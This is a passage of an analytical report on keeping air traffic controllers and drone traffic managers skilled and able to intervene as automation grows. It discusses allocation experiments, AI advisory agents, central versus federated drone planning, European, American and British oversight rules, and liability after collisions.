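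In the last and most realistic experiment, 14 controllers worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, with 25 to 35 aircraft at a time. The software handled about half the flights, and this time the controllers could not change the allocation. One run allocated flights by type, giving the software those to or from Amsterdam and those that crossed the sector with less than 5,000 feet of height change. For the other run, de Rooij predicted which flights would come close to each other and assigned both flights in each pair to either the software or the controller.

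| Result | Flights divided by type | Neighbouring flights kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alerts, all controllers | 8 | 0 |
| Height instructions per controller | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who disliked the scheme "a great deal" | 5 | 0 |

Most of the eight alerts came from one flaw in the software, which did not account for the agreements between neighbouring centres. It brought Amsterdam arrivals down too late, into the path of a westbound flight that the controller was handling. De Rooij notes that this conflict would not have arisen in current operations. Adding these agreements to the software might remove much of the difference between the two schemes.

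Nine of the controllers preferred the second scheme, two preferred the first and three were indifferent. The controllers reported significantly less work under the second scheme only in the last five minutes, when the first scheme happened to leave them with more flights.

The extra height instructions matter more for practice. Under the second scheme, controllers spent less effort checking their flights against the software's and more on conflicts among their own flights, where they could choose which aircraft to move. This work is close to their ordinary job.

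Keeping controllers in practice also lengthened some flights. Across all the runs, 109 flights flew further under a controller than under the software, and only 18 flew a shorter distance. Part of the extra distance came from controllers steering around automated flights, so better software might reduce it. But an airline might still ask why its aircraft should take a longer route to keep a controller in practice.

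De Rooij argues that a controller's share of the traffic should not fall below some minimum, because a controller with almost nothing to do risks boredom and a loss of skill. On a quiet day, the system would have to give the controller simple flights that it could have handled itself. He does not set the minimum, and his experimental runs of 25 or 90 minutes were too short to establish it. He also assumed that the software never failed, so the experiments do not show whether controllers who had kept half the flights could take over the other half.

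### Advice that matches the controller's own solutions

Software can also advise on every conflict and leave each decision to the controller. The European research project MAHALO studied whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, and whether explaining the advice helps. Linköping University describes two learning systems built for the project, one that imitated the solutions groups of controllers preferred and one that searched for the best solution by its own measure.

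*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes trials in which researchers first recorded how controllers in two countries solved conflicts, then trained the software on the results. In the main trials, each controller received advice based on her own habits, the group's average or the optimising system. The display showed a simple line for the proposed course, a fuller diagram, or the diagram with a written explanation.

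Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli report that in simulations with 34 controllers, the degree to which advice was personalised affected how the controllers resolved conflicts, how they rated the advice and whether they accepted it. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* adds that controllers were more open to systems that agreed with their preferred solutions and did not increase their workload. They were less keen to accept every proposal or to act on one without inspecting it first.

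Acceptance is a doubtful goal if the aim is to preserve skill. A controller who receives the solution she would have chosen has little reason to work it out herself, and after a few hundred such proposals she may stop trying. Advice copied from her own habits would also repeat her mistakes. An unfamiliar solution with a clear explanation might teach her more. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls this combination "Peculiar AI" and reserves "Perfect AI" for advice that matches the controller's approach and comes with an explanation. Those labels fit a tool that people should like using, but a good training tool might need to propose some unfamiliar solutions.

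De Rooij suggests reversing the order, so that the controller solves the problem first and the software then offers a clearly better alternative if it has one. If the controller is about to turn an aircraft left, the software might show her that a right turn would give the same separation with less delay. She would get practice and immediate feedback on each conflict. However, this would save her little work, and de Rooij has not tested it.

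### Editing the plan and leaving the rest to software

Swedish rail traffic control offers a model called control by replanning, in which dispatchers edit the traffic plan and automation carries it out. If a goods train is running late, for instance, a dispatcher can change where a faster train will overtake it without setting each signal by hand.

Dispatchers who work this way still practise looking ahead and choosing between solutions, the skills a supervisor needs to judge a plan. They get less practice at carrying out the plan, so they would need separate training for days when the automation fails.

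The approach resembles the Linköping task of rearranging two delivery services before take-off. But trains can pass each other only where there is a second track, so the dispatcher has few options. Drones over a city have far more possible routes, and nobody could edit them all, so a drone traffic manager would have to edit larger units, such as a corridor, a height band or a whole delivery service.

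### An agent that controls or one that recommends

Britain's Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is exploring AI agents for air traffic control. For the project, Procter and Rouncefield observed work in two UK control rooms and interviewed controllers. Their paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), describes two possible uses of an agent, neither of which they tested. The agent could control a sector while a person supervises and steps in when needed, or it could recommend instructions for the controller to accept or reject.

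The first use would take away most of the controller's practice, and Procter and Rouncefield cite several warnings that this could erode her skills. It could also conflict with the UK rule that controllers must complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to keep the approval that lets them work a sector. A regulator would have to decide whether hours spent watching an agent count. If they did, a controller could meet the requirement for a year without separating any aircraft herself.

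Under the second use, every hour would count, because she would still give all the instructions. But she might only be passing on the agent's recommendations, and a record of her hours would not show whether she was. She would stay in practice only if she regularly worked out her own answer before looking at the agent's.

The study also describes how controllers learn when to trust a tool. They remember the unusual cases in which it tends to be wrong, compare it with other tools, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. In an August 2026 article republished by Stuff, Procter quotes a controller who remembers the nervousness when an automatic conflict alert was introduced. Confidence grew once controllers had learned "the small minority of situations" in which its predictions were wrong.

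Those controllers were separating the traffic themselves, so they could compare each alert with their own view of the situation. Someone who only supervises an agent forms fewer views of her own to compare with the agent's decisions, and new staff who had never controlled the sector would have even fewer. It therefore seems better to introduce the recommending agent first, even if the long-term plan is to let it control traffic.

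Controllers told Procter that they could imagine an agent as a second controller that makes suggestions, provided it could show why a suggestion was good. Bluebird proposes that the agent always show which aircraft it is considering. The project is also building a digital twin, a detailed virtual model of UK airspace, to train and evaluate agents. Procter presents this as work in progress and gives no results from trials with agents. Controllers could also use the model to rehearse an agent's failure in their own sector with realistic traffic.

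### When only the hard cases are left

In *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to giving software the routine work and leaving people "exclusively responsible for rare high-complexity situations". Following Bainbridge, it calls this the left-over strategy, because people get whatever the designers could not automate. Those people may well be out of the loop when a hard case arrives.

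IFATCA wants people and technology to share the work continuously, with the human operator always in control. It would drop the usual scales of automation because they treat removing the human as the final step. Its process for new projects includes identifying which of the controllers' competencies a tool will affect, analysing the mental work involved, and testing. This would at least force project teams to consider what practice controllers might lose before installing anything.

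Controllers wrote much of this guidance, and their federation, IFATCA, has an interest in keeping them employed. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) presented the guidance to the federation's annual conference as an information paper. The guidance draws on theory and working experience, so it explains how the left-over strategy could fail but gives weaker evidence of how often it does.

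The objection is strongest when hard cases are rare. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues propose a system in which roles shift during the work. Software would handle routine, high-volume tasks and pass control rapidly to the controller in an emergency, so she would have to take over when the work is hardest. They recognise this danger and call for meaningful roles that keep people engaged, and for handovers that allow controllers time to understand the situation again. The paper is a proposal and does not establish how much time they need.

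Flight allocation at Maastricht is less likely to leave controllers out of practice, because complex flights arrive all day. A controller who handles half the traffic, including most of the climbs and descents, gets plenty of demanding practice, and might even get more per hour than she does now.

Controllers still need some easy flights. Without them, trainees would have to start with problems that challenge experienced colleagues. To climb an aircraft through busy airspace, a controller also has to know where the level flights are, and controllers in de Rooij's research knew less about flights they had handed to automation. Finally, a shift of only difficult work leaves no time to recover, and tired controllers miss more of the conflicts that software overlooks.

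A centre could answer the objection by reserving some easy flights for people. Trainees would get more of them than experienced controllers, and everyone would occasionally handle all the traffic in a quiet sector. This practice would use up some of the capacity the automation was meant to add, so managers would be tempted to cancel it on busy days. A written minimum, like the 14 hours, would be harder to cancel.

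### Manual shifts, simulators and rotation

Three more direct remedies, which exercise different skills, are to schedule periods of manual work, practise failures in a simulator, and rotate people between roles.

During manual periods, controllers handle real traffic, with real pilots and weather. For safety, a centre would probably schedule these periods when traffic is light, so controllers would get the least practice with heavy traffic, when a failure would do the most harm. A simulator can reproduce heavy traffic, along with faults that a controller might never see in a whole career, but controllers in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong.

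De Rooij cites a 2022 study by Kenny and Li in which controllers reported losing skill while traffic was very low during the pandemic, and then had to spend more time in the simulator to stay proficient under heavy loads. The study shows that the industry already treats simulator time as a remedy for lost skill, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy works, because it does not compare these controllers with others who went without the extra sessions.

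Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotation between roles, continued hands-on controlling, and training in an agent's methods and limits, which they say "may help". Rotation maintains a skill only if the other role uses it. A supervisor would get practice from a week in a sector without an agent, but moving her between automated sectors would only vary her work.

How often controllers need to practise depends on how fast their skills fade. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller loses 5% of her remaining skill each month and that one session restores it fully. She would fall to 90% after two months and 74% after six, so a centre that wanted to keep her at 90% would need to hold a session every two months. With only an annual refresher, she would fall to 54% before each session. Real skills fade at different rates, and one session may not fully restore them, so each centre would have to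 measure how its own controllers' skills fade and recover.

The evidence that such schemes preserve skill over months is indirect. The closest is the study of airline pilots in which recent practice mattered more than total experience. None of the simulations described here followed controllers long enough to test a schedule. A useful trial would run for at least a year and give three groups the same number of hours each month, one on live traffic, one on simulated failures and one in a rotating role. It would test everyone without automation each quarter.

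### Choosing work for people among hundreds of drones

De Rooij's even split would not work for a city's drones. If 200 are in the air and an average flight lasts 40 minutes, 300 flights take off every hour. Suppose a person needs three minutes for each flight assigned to her, roughly the time the Linköping operator took to rearrange two services. Handling half the flights would then take 450 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy between seven and eight people without a break.

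Handling only exceptions is more manageable. If 5% of flights go to people, there are 15 an hour, which take 45 minutes to handle. At 10%, they take 90 minutes, and one manager can no longer keep up. The definition of an exception therefore matters. Medical, emergency and unusual flights are the obvious candidates, but in a city with a busy hospital delivery service, medical flights alone might exceed the limit.

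Many medical flights are also routine. A drone that carries blood samples along the same route between two hospitals every hour needs priority, which software can give it under rules people have set. A person does not need to plan its route, and the flight would be a poor choice for practice because a mistake could harm a patient. A manager is more useful when a case calls for judgement, for example when two urgent flights need the same landing site or the police ask to fly a drone into a closed area.

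Keeping neighbouring flights together worked well at Maastricht but would be difficult here. In dense traffic, one drone passes near a second, the second near a third, and so on, until almost every flight belongs to the same group. A manager who took one drone would have to take most of the others. The software would instead have to move its own drones out of the way of hers. De Rooij made a similar recommendation for airliners, that software should resolve a mixed conflict itself when it has a simple way to do so by moving its own flight.

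Exceptions would also give a manager uneven practice. She might have six in one hour and none in the next three, and few would resemble the one before. To fill the gaps, the system could regularly give her an ordinary planning problem, such as fitting a new delivery service around two existing ones. She would work out a solution before seeing the software's, and the drones would follow whichever plan passed the safety checks. If there was no time to wait for her, the drones could follow the software's plan and she could compare it with her own afterwards.

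Such problems could come from live traffic without putting any drone at risk, and one an hour would take her a few minutes. They would also leave a record of how often she found a better plan than the software and how often she missed a fault, which hours on duty do not measure. Nobody has shown that such practice would prepare her for a real failure. But it suits people who will never steer the drones, because it exercises the planning and judgement they would still need.

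## One central planner or several, and what the rules ask of people

Even a well-trained drone traffic manager needs a system that lets her act on her judgement. How much she can do depends partly on whether one organisation, several companies or the drones themselves plan the traffic. It also depends on the law, which may require her to be present without ensuring she can do anything useful.

Anyone who dislikes "The Computer in Brussels" might hope that dividing the planning among several systems would give control back to people. To test this, suppose a fire breaks out in a district where five companies fly deliveries, and the fire service wants every drone out of the way within two minutes.

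| Arrangement | Who can change a flight's plan | Who sees all the traffic | Clearing the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central planner | The planner's staff, if the software lets them | The planner | One instruction |
| Federated system | Each operator, for its own flights | Possibly nobody | Five companies act separately, unless common rules let someone close the airspace |
| Drones that keep themselves apart | Each drone's software, within limits its operator sets | Nobody | Each drone has to receive the closure or detect the danger |

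Real systems mix these arrangements. The drones in a federated system, for example, may still dodge one another in flight.

### China's platforms and America's federation

China comes closest to central control. Under interim regulations in force since January 2024, the state runs a national platform for supervising drones. An operator that needs approval for a flight normally applies by noon the day before, and the air traffic authority answers by nine that evening, so officials have hours to judge the request. But an operator that flies regularly in a fixed area can get long-term approval and then only has to file its plans for the record. Frequent deliveries would presumably use that route, so officials would judge the service once rather than judging each day's flights. Shenzhen has also developed its own city platform, the Smart Integrated Lower Airspace System. A city platform can show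 all the traffic on one screen, but the people watching it also need a way to command the drones to move.

In the United States, the FAA wants to approve and regulate companies called automated data service providers, which would help keep drones apart. A drone operator could hire one or act as its own. In *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Butterworth-Hayes quotes Reinaldo Negron, Wing's head of drone traffic management (UTM), who expects the proposal to speed up a "distributed, interoperable" system. Negron points out that companies already use the system's shared services every day in five states. Wing helped build that system and has an interest in keeping it.

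Commercial UAV News describes the American approach as cooperative rather than directive. Operators tell one another about changes in flight, which works only if the aircraft involved share their positions electronically.

The emergency button that Airspace Link has added to its American UTM software shows what "cooperative" means in practice. According to Autonomy Global's *The Digital Roadway to the Sky*, a public agency can use the button to mark a mission as urgent. The software then notifies every commercial operator whose flights overlap with the mission, but it does not stop those flights.

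In the invented fire, each of the five companies would get the message and decide what to do. If each had a 90% chance of clearing its drones within two minutes, independently of the others, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did so (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The FAA can restrict airspace by law, but issuing a formal restriction usually takes longer than a fire officer would want to wait.

A federation can limit the effects of a software failure. If one company's planner stops, the other four companies can keep flying, whereas the British failure of August 2023 affected the whole country. But the companies exchange plans under a common technical standard, and a mistake in it could affect them all.

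### Leaving it to the drones

A team at Cornell University is working on the third arrangement. Mehrnaz Sabet, the doctoral student who leads it, compares drones to cars, whose drivers may know their whole route but don't coordinate it with every other driver before leaving. They rely on traffic laws and signals and adjust as they go. NASA, which sponsors the work, reports that operators would still file flight plans under Sabet's scheme, but the drones would resolve conflicts with one another in the air.

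The students could not fly 100 drones at once, so they built a virtual city and ran the simulation on board a real drone, which manoeuvred over an open field as if among buildings and heavy traffic. They later put two real drones, each running the simulation, on a collision course to test how well they coordinated to avoid each other. Kopardekar, now acting director of NASA's Airspace Operations and Safety Program, reports over 10,000 runs and more than a million flight paths, or roughly 100 paths a run. NASA's account gives no rate of collisions or near misses, so the number of runs is little evidence of how safe the method is. The work also leaves people with even less to do during a flight, because the aim is for drones to correct their own paths.

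Companies disagree about how much to settle before take-off. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that in 2026 Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differed over strategic deconfliction (planning before flight) and dynamic deconfliction (adjusting during it). Elsewhere, Negron made Wing's case for planning, telling Butterworth-Hayes that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had independently validated the safety case for strategic deconfliction and that flight data supported it.

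That evidence concerns drones sharing airspace with other drones. Many helicopters don't exchange plans with delivery companies, so an ambulance helicopter may cross the companies' routes however well they have coordinated them. A busy city would therefore need in-flight avoidance as well as route planning.

In-flight avoidance depends on what a drone can detect. The FAA has proposed that drones give way to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Jim Moore of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by Butterworth-Hayes, reads the draft as letting aircraft that don't broadcast keep their right of way only in certain places, such as near airports and over densely populated areas. The association wants drones to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that some drone operators warned against too broad a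 requirement, because the technology for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast is complex and limited.

In-flight deconfliction can also be centralised. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* describes a company developing a "digital air traffic controller" for drones in flight. If one such program served a whole city, it would again be a central planner, and people would have even less time to question its decisions.

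### Does spreading the planning return control to people?

Dividing the planning mostly moves control from one planner to several companies, and software still makes the plans inside each company. A supervisor at Flytrex can cancel a Flytrex flight but cannot move one of Wing's. When the two companies' plans overlap, neither supervisor chooses which plan changes. A supervisor probably has more say over her own fleet than she would under a central planner, and much less over the airspace around it.

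City residents may also lose out. If five companies fly over one street in the evening, each can truthfully say that its own flights are within the noise limits. Somebody has to add up the noise from all five and have the authority to cap the total.

A command that a named person can give and every provider must obey solves both problems. For the people on duty, having this command matters more than the number of planners. A federation with it could clear the district as fast as a central planner. Staff under a central planner would need it too, because without it they would be as powerless as the supervisor with the ten-second countdown.

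### Starting from the accidents

Poh's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures*, offers a way to decide who should have which command. It uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. Designers look for situations in which an instruction would be dangerous, badly timed or missing when needed. They turn these into requirements, and the requirements into responsibilities, each with the actions and feedback needed to carry it out. They then decide who or what should hold each responsibility by comparing how the possible arrangements behave in the dangerous situations.

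Poh tried the method on air traffic management for urban air mobility (air taxis and similar flights over cities). He first compared ways of assigning responsibility for collision avoidance, then refined an arrangement that shares it. In the second round of analysis, he examined how sharing can go wrong, using the example of a mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany.

In that accident, in July 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet were converging at night. The controller instructed the airliner's crew to descend, while their on-board warning system instructed them to climb. They followed the controller, but the cargo jet's crew had also been instructed to descend by their own warning system, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Both the controller's instructions and the warning systems' were meant to prevent a collision, but the controller did not know what the warning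 systems had advised.

Under Poh's method, the analysis determines people's share of the work, so they aren't guaranteed any particular role. But the method does expose jobs that exist in name only. For the fire, a designer would write down that someone must be able to clear the district, then ask which command does it and how that person learns that the last drone has left. The first question would show that the emergency button is inadequate, because it only sends a message and has no effect on the flights.

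The thesis demonstrates a design method on paper, and the method's developer carried out the demonstration. The method can show that a supervisor lacks a command or a piece of information, but simulator tests are needed to show whether she would use either well.

### What European law requires for drone traffic

The European Union has something close to a federation with a human override. Under Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, a country can designate U-space airspace in which drone operators must use certified service providers. Several providers can serve the same airspace, and each must identify the drones, tell operators about airspace limits, authorise flights and report nearby traffic.

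A provider authorises flights of equal priority in the order the requests arrive, with special operations such as police and medical flights going first. It must also keep checking its authorisations against new restrictions and emergencies among crewed aircraft, and change or withdraw them where necessary, but no person has to approve the authorisations, changes or withdrawals.

Air traffic controllers hold the override. Where U-space lies in controlled airspace, they can temporarily shrink the area open to drones, as the Delft controllers did in simulation. The rules provide this power for short-term changes in crewed traffic, so an approaching helicopter is a clear reason to use it, but a street festival or a noise complaint is not. Uncontrolled airspace has no controller to use it, so a city that wanted to protect a festival there would need some other restriction from the national authorities.

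A second set of European rules covers the drone's operator and is less clear about the human role. European law defines a remote pilot as someone who flies the drone by hand or monitors it while "remaining able to intervene". It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, which conflicts with the first definition. For autonomous operations, the law has the operator allocate the pilot's tasks instead, so a company can fly without a remote pilot if the authority approves the operation.

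Nawaz (2025), in *Towards regulating human oversight*, argues that self-operating drones challenge EU law in three ways: its definition of the remote pilot is problematic, it treats fully autonomous operations paradoxically, and its design rules are inadequate. He recommends reconsidering the different human roles and the law's "operation-centric" approach. This legal argument concerns the text of the rules, so it doesn't depend on how many autonomous flights there are. European law also doesn't define the job of a drone traffic manager, who is neither a remote pilot nor an air traffic controller, though it defines both of those jobs.

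### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes human oversight much more fully. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its decisions and stop it safely. These requirements cover most of what the supervisor with the ten-second countdown lacked.

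But the Act leaves most aviation AI to aviation law. Its list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic, and most of its duties do not apply directly to AI in aircraft and drones that aviation law already covers. The European Commission must take the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes future aviation rules on AI safety components, including rules for air traffic management. The Act leaves open how strictly the Commission must do this.

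The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, this duty is outside the section that aviation rules must take into account. Aviation could therefore end up with a requirement that people be able to oversee the software, but need its own rule about who those people should be. Such a rule already exists for controllers, who need a licence.

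The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts systems by how they share work with people. At level 1, the software assists a person who keeps full authority. At level 2, the person and the software work as a team, and in the more advanced form the person has only partial authority. At level 3, the software makes the decisions, and the person either steps in when it raises an alert or has no part in the operation. The detailed guidance covers levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA began to turn its guidance into formal specifications.

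A planner that reroutes a city's drones by itself and calls a supervisor only when it has trouble would be at level 3. EASA's detailed work therefore largely doesn't cover the dense traffic this field is preparing for.

Two official documents nevertheless describe the left-over role that IFATCA objects to, in which the software calls on a person when it reaches its limits. The 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic management, looks ahead to 2045 and describes software that handles traffic by itself within a predefined scope, with people stepping in outside it. JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, has a scale of drone automation that runs from manual flight at level 0 to full automation at level 5, with management by exception at level 4. Neither document is binding. A roadmap that aims for this role needs to include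 a plan for keeping that person's skills up.

### The American proposal

The FAA published its draft of Part 108, the general rule for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, in August 2025 and reopened it for comments in January 2026. The final version went to the White House for review in July. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not yet public, and AVweb reported on 3 December that the review was still under way. The details below come from the 2025 draft and may have changed.

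The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions at companies whose size or risk requires an operating certificate. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety, including staff training. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither needs a pilot's certificate or any other individual FAA certificate. Commercial UAV News calls this a shift from certifying individuals to holding the company accountable.

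The draft thus requires a person who watches and can step in, but it does much less to ensure that this person can judge what they see. Duquette, in *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, objects that supervisors and coordinators need only be "familiar" with the airspace and its restrictions, and that the draft sets no standard for gaining or proving that familiarity. She wants them to hold an FAA certificate, pass an examination and renew their training every 12 months. The draft is more exact about security than about knowledge of traffic, since the government would check these employees' backgrounds, in some cases with fingerprints.

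Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, takes that job as her model. At US airlines, a dispatcher on the ground plans the flight and shares responsibility for the plan with the captain. Dispatchers must complete formal training and pass tests to get an FAA certificate. The job is a good precedent for a drone traffic manager because it shows that someone who never touches the controls can still have a recognised skill and be responsible for a plan. The dispatcher's exam would need changes, though, because dispatchers plan flights one at a time.

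The FAA's draft rules also leave open how many drones one person may oversee. The FAA would assess case by case any proposal for one person to fly several. Some experts in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* read the draft as allowing one supervisor to oversee a whole fleet in certain routine operations, and found it inconsistent on this point. A supervisor's duty to intervene offers little protection if forty drones can need her attention in the same minute.

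Butterworth-Hayes raises a different worry for air traffic controllers. They may have to talk to flight coordinators and data service providers, and it isn't clear whether these newcomers will have the training and equipment for it, or how much work talking to them will add in the tower.

### The British proposal, and the rules side by side

The Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations*, published in May 2026 and open for comment until 28 August, proposes moving gradually from airspace reserved for drones to airspace they share with everyone else. UTM providers would deliver one or more of three mandatory services: flight authorisation, conflict management and "geo consciousness" (awareness of airspace limits). A common information provider would connect the UTM providers with air traffic control.

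The authority stresses that this is its current thinking and not a regulation. One of its objectives is to clarify the roles of the organisations involved: the regulator, air traffic service providers, UTM providers and drone operators. It is sensible to define these roles before those of individual staff, but British law does not yet describe the job of a drone traffic manager.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Must a person be present? | Must she be able to intervene? | Must she be competent to judge? |
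|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU U-space rules | In force | A controller, in controlled airspace | Yes, by limiting the area open to drones | Yes, through a controller's licence, which centres on crewed traffic |
| EU drone operating rules | In force | A remote pilot, except in autonomous operations | Yes, with the same exception | Remote pilots need training |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Reaches aviation through future aviation rules | People must be able to oversee the system in use | Yes | The design must help her understand it, but the staffing duty does not carry over |
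| EASA's levels | Guidance | At levels 1 and 2 | Fully at level 1, less at higher levels | She needs explanations she can use |
| US Part 108 | 2025 draft, final text under review | A flight coordinator, at certified operators | Yes, "if necessary" | The company trains her, and the FAA does not examine her |
| UK concept, ATM Master Plan, JARUS scale | Not binding | No legal requirement | No legal requirement | No legal requirement |

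Lawmakers have found it easier to require that a person be present and able to intervene than to require that the person use judgement. None of these rules sets a minimum time for a decision, so a company could meet the American draft's wording by giving a coordinator a stop button and eleven seconds to use it.

### Who answers for a collision

Suppose drones from two companies collide over a street and injure a pedestrian. Software had approved both routes, and each company's supervisor had followed the plan.

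The pedestrian would normally claim against the companies that flew the drones, which might then try to recover the money from the planning software's supplier. A new EU directive on product liability makes it easier to claim directly against the supplier. It counts software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that a defect in it caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. National laws must apply the directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It will not cover every bad plan, because the software may have worked as intended if, for example, the drones collided because a regulator had approved a spacing that was too small.

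How well a supervisor can defend herself by saying "I followed the plan" depends on what she could have done instead. The defence is weak if a clear warning reached her two minutes earlier and she could have stopped the drone with a button, but strong if she had eleven seconds and no alternative route. The American draft makes the defence harder because its duty to intervene "if necessary" means that following the plan is sometimes wrong. Unless the rules state how much time and information a supervisor must have, a court would have to decide afterwards what was reasonable.

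Records will affect who is blamed. Under the FAA draft, the operator would keep the flight path and the names of the people assigned to each flight, and the data service provider would keep its test results and software revisions. Investigators could find out which version of the software made the plan, but perhaps not who chose the spacing. Recording who approved each important setting would help satisfy the tracing condition, which requires that someone who understands the system can answer for it.

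Courts can hold people other than the controller responsible for a collision. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. The controller had been working alone that night, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance. It is not known whether the court would also have convicted the controller, because a man who had lost his family in the crash killed him three years before the verdict.

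Under the "just culture" rules in European law, employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate violation. The rules do not prevent criminal prosecution. They are also written for people who made a mistake, a description that poorly fits a supervisor who approved what the system gave her and had no means of doing better.

### Certifying the supervisor's part of the system

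Certification could settle some of these questions before an accident. EASA's guidance calls for evidence of how developers trained and tested the software, and for explanations that reach the user in time and in enough detail to be useful. A certifier could use the second requirement to reject the ten-second screen, which gave no reason for the reroute.

Poh adds that designers should write down the assumptions behind a design, turn them into requirements, and keep checking them once the system is in service. For example, a design might assume that a supervisor notices an alert within four seconds. If the logs later showed an average of nine, the operator would have to lengthen the warning time or give each supervisor fewer drones. Without that check, a system could stay approved long after the work had changed.

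Cornell's mixture of real and virtual traffic could be used to test this. The students have already used it to recreate a 2025 accident in Arizona in which two drones hit a stationary crane, and to show how the drones could have avoided it. According to the team, the FAA is interested in using the method to evaluate drone operations as they become more complex. The tests so far concern the drones, but adding a human supervisor and timing her response to a planted fault would let a regulator test her chances of stopping a collision before giving her that responsibility.
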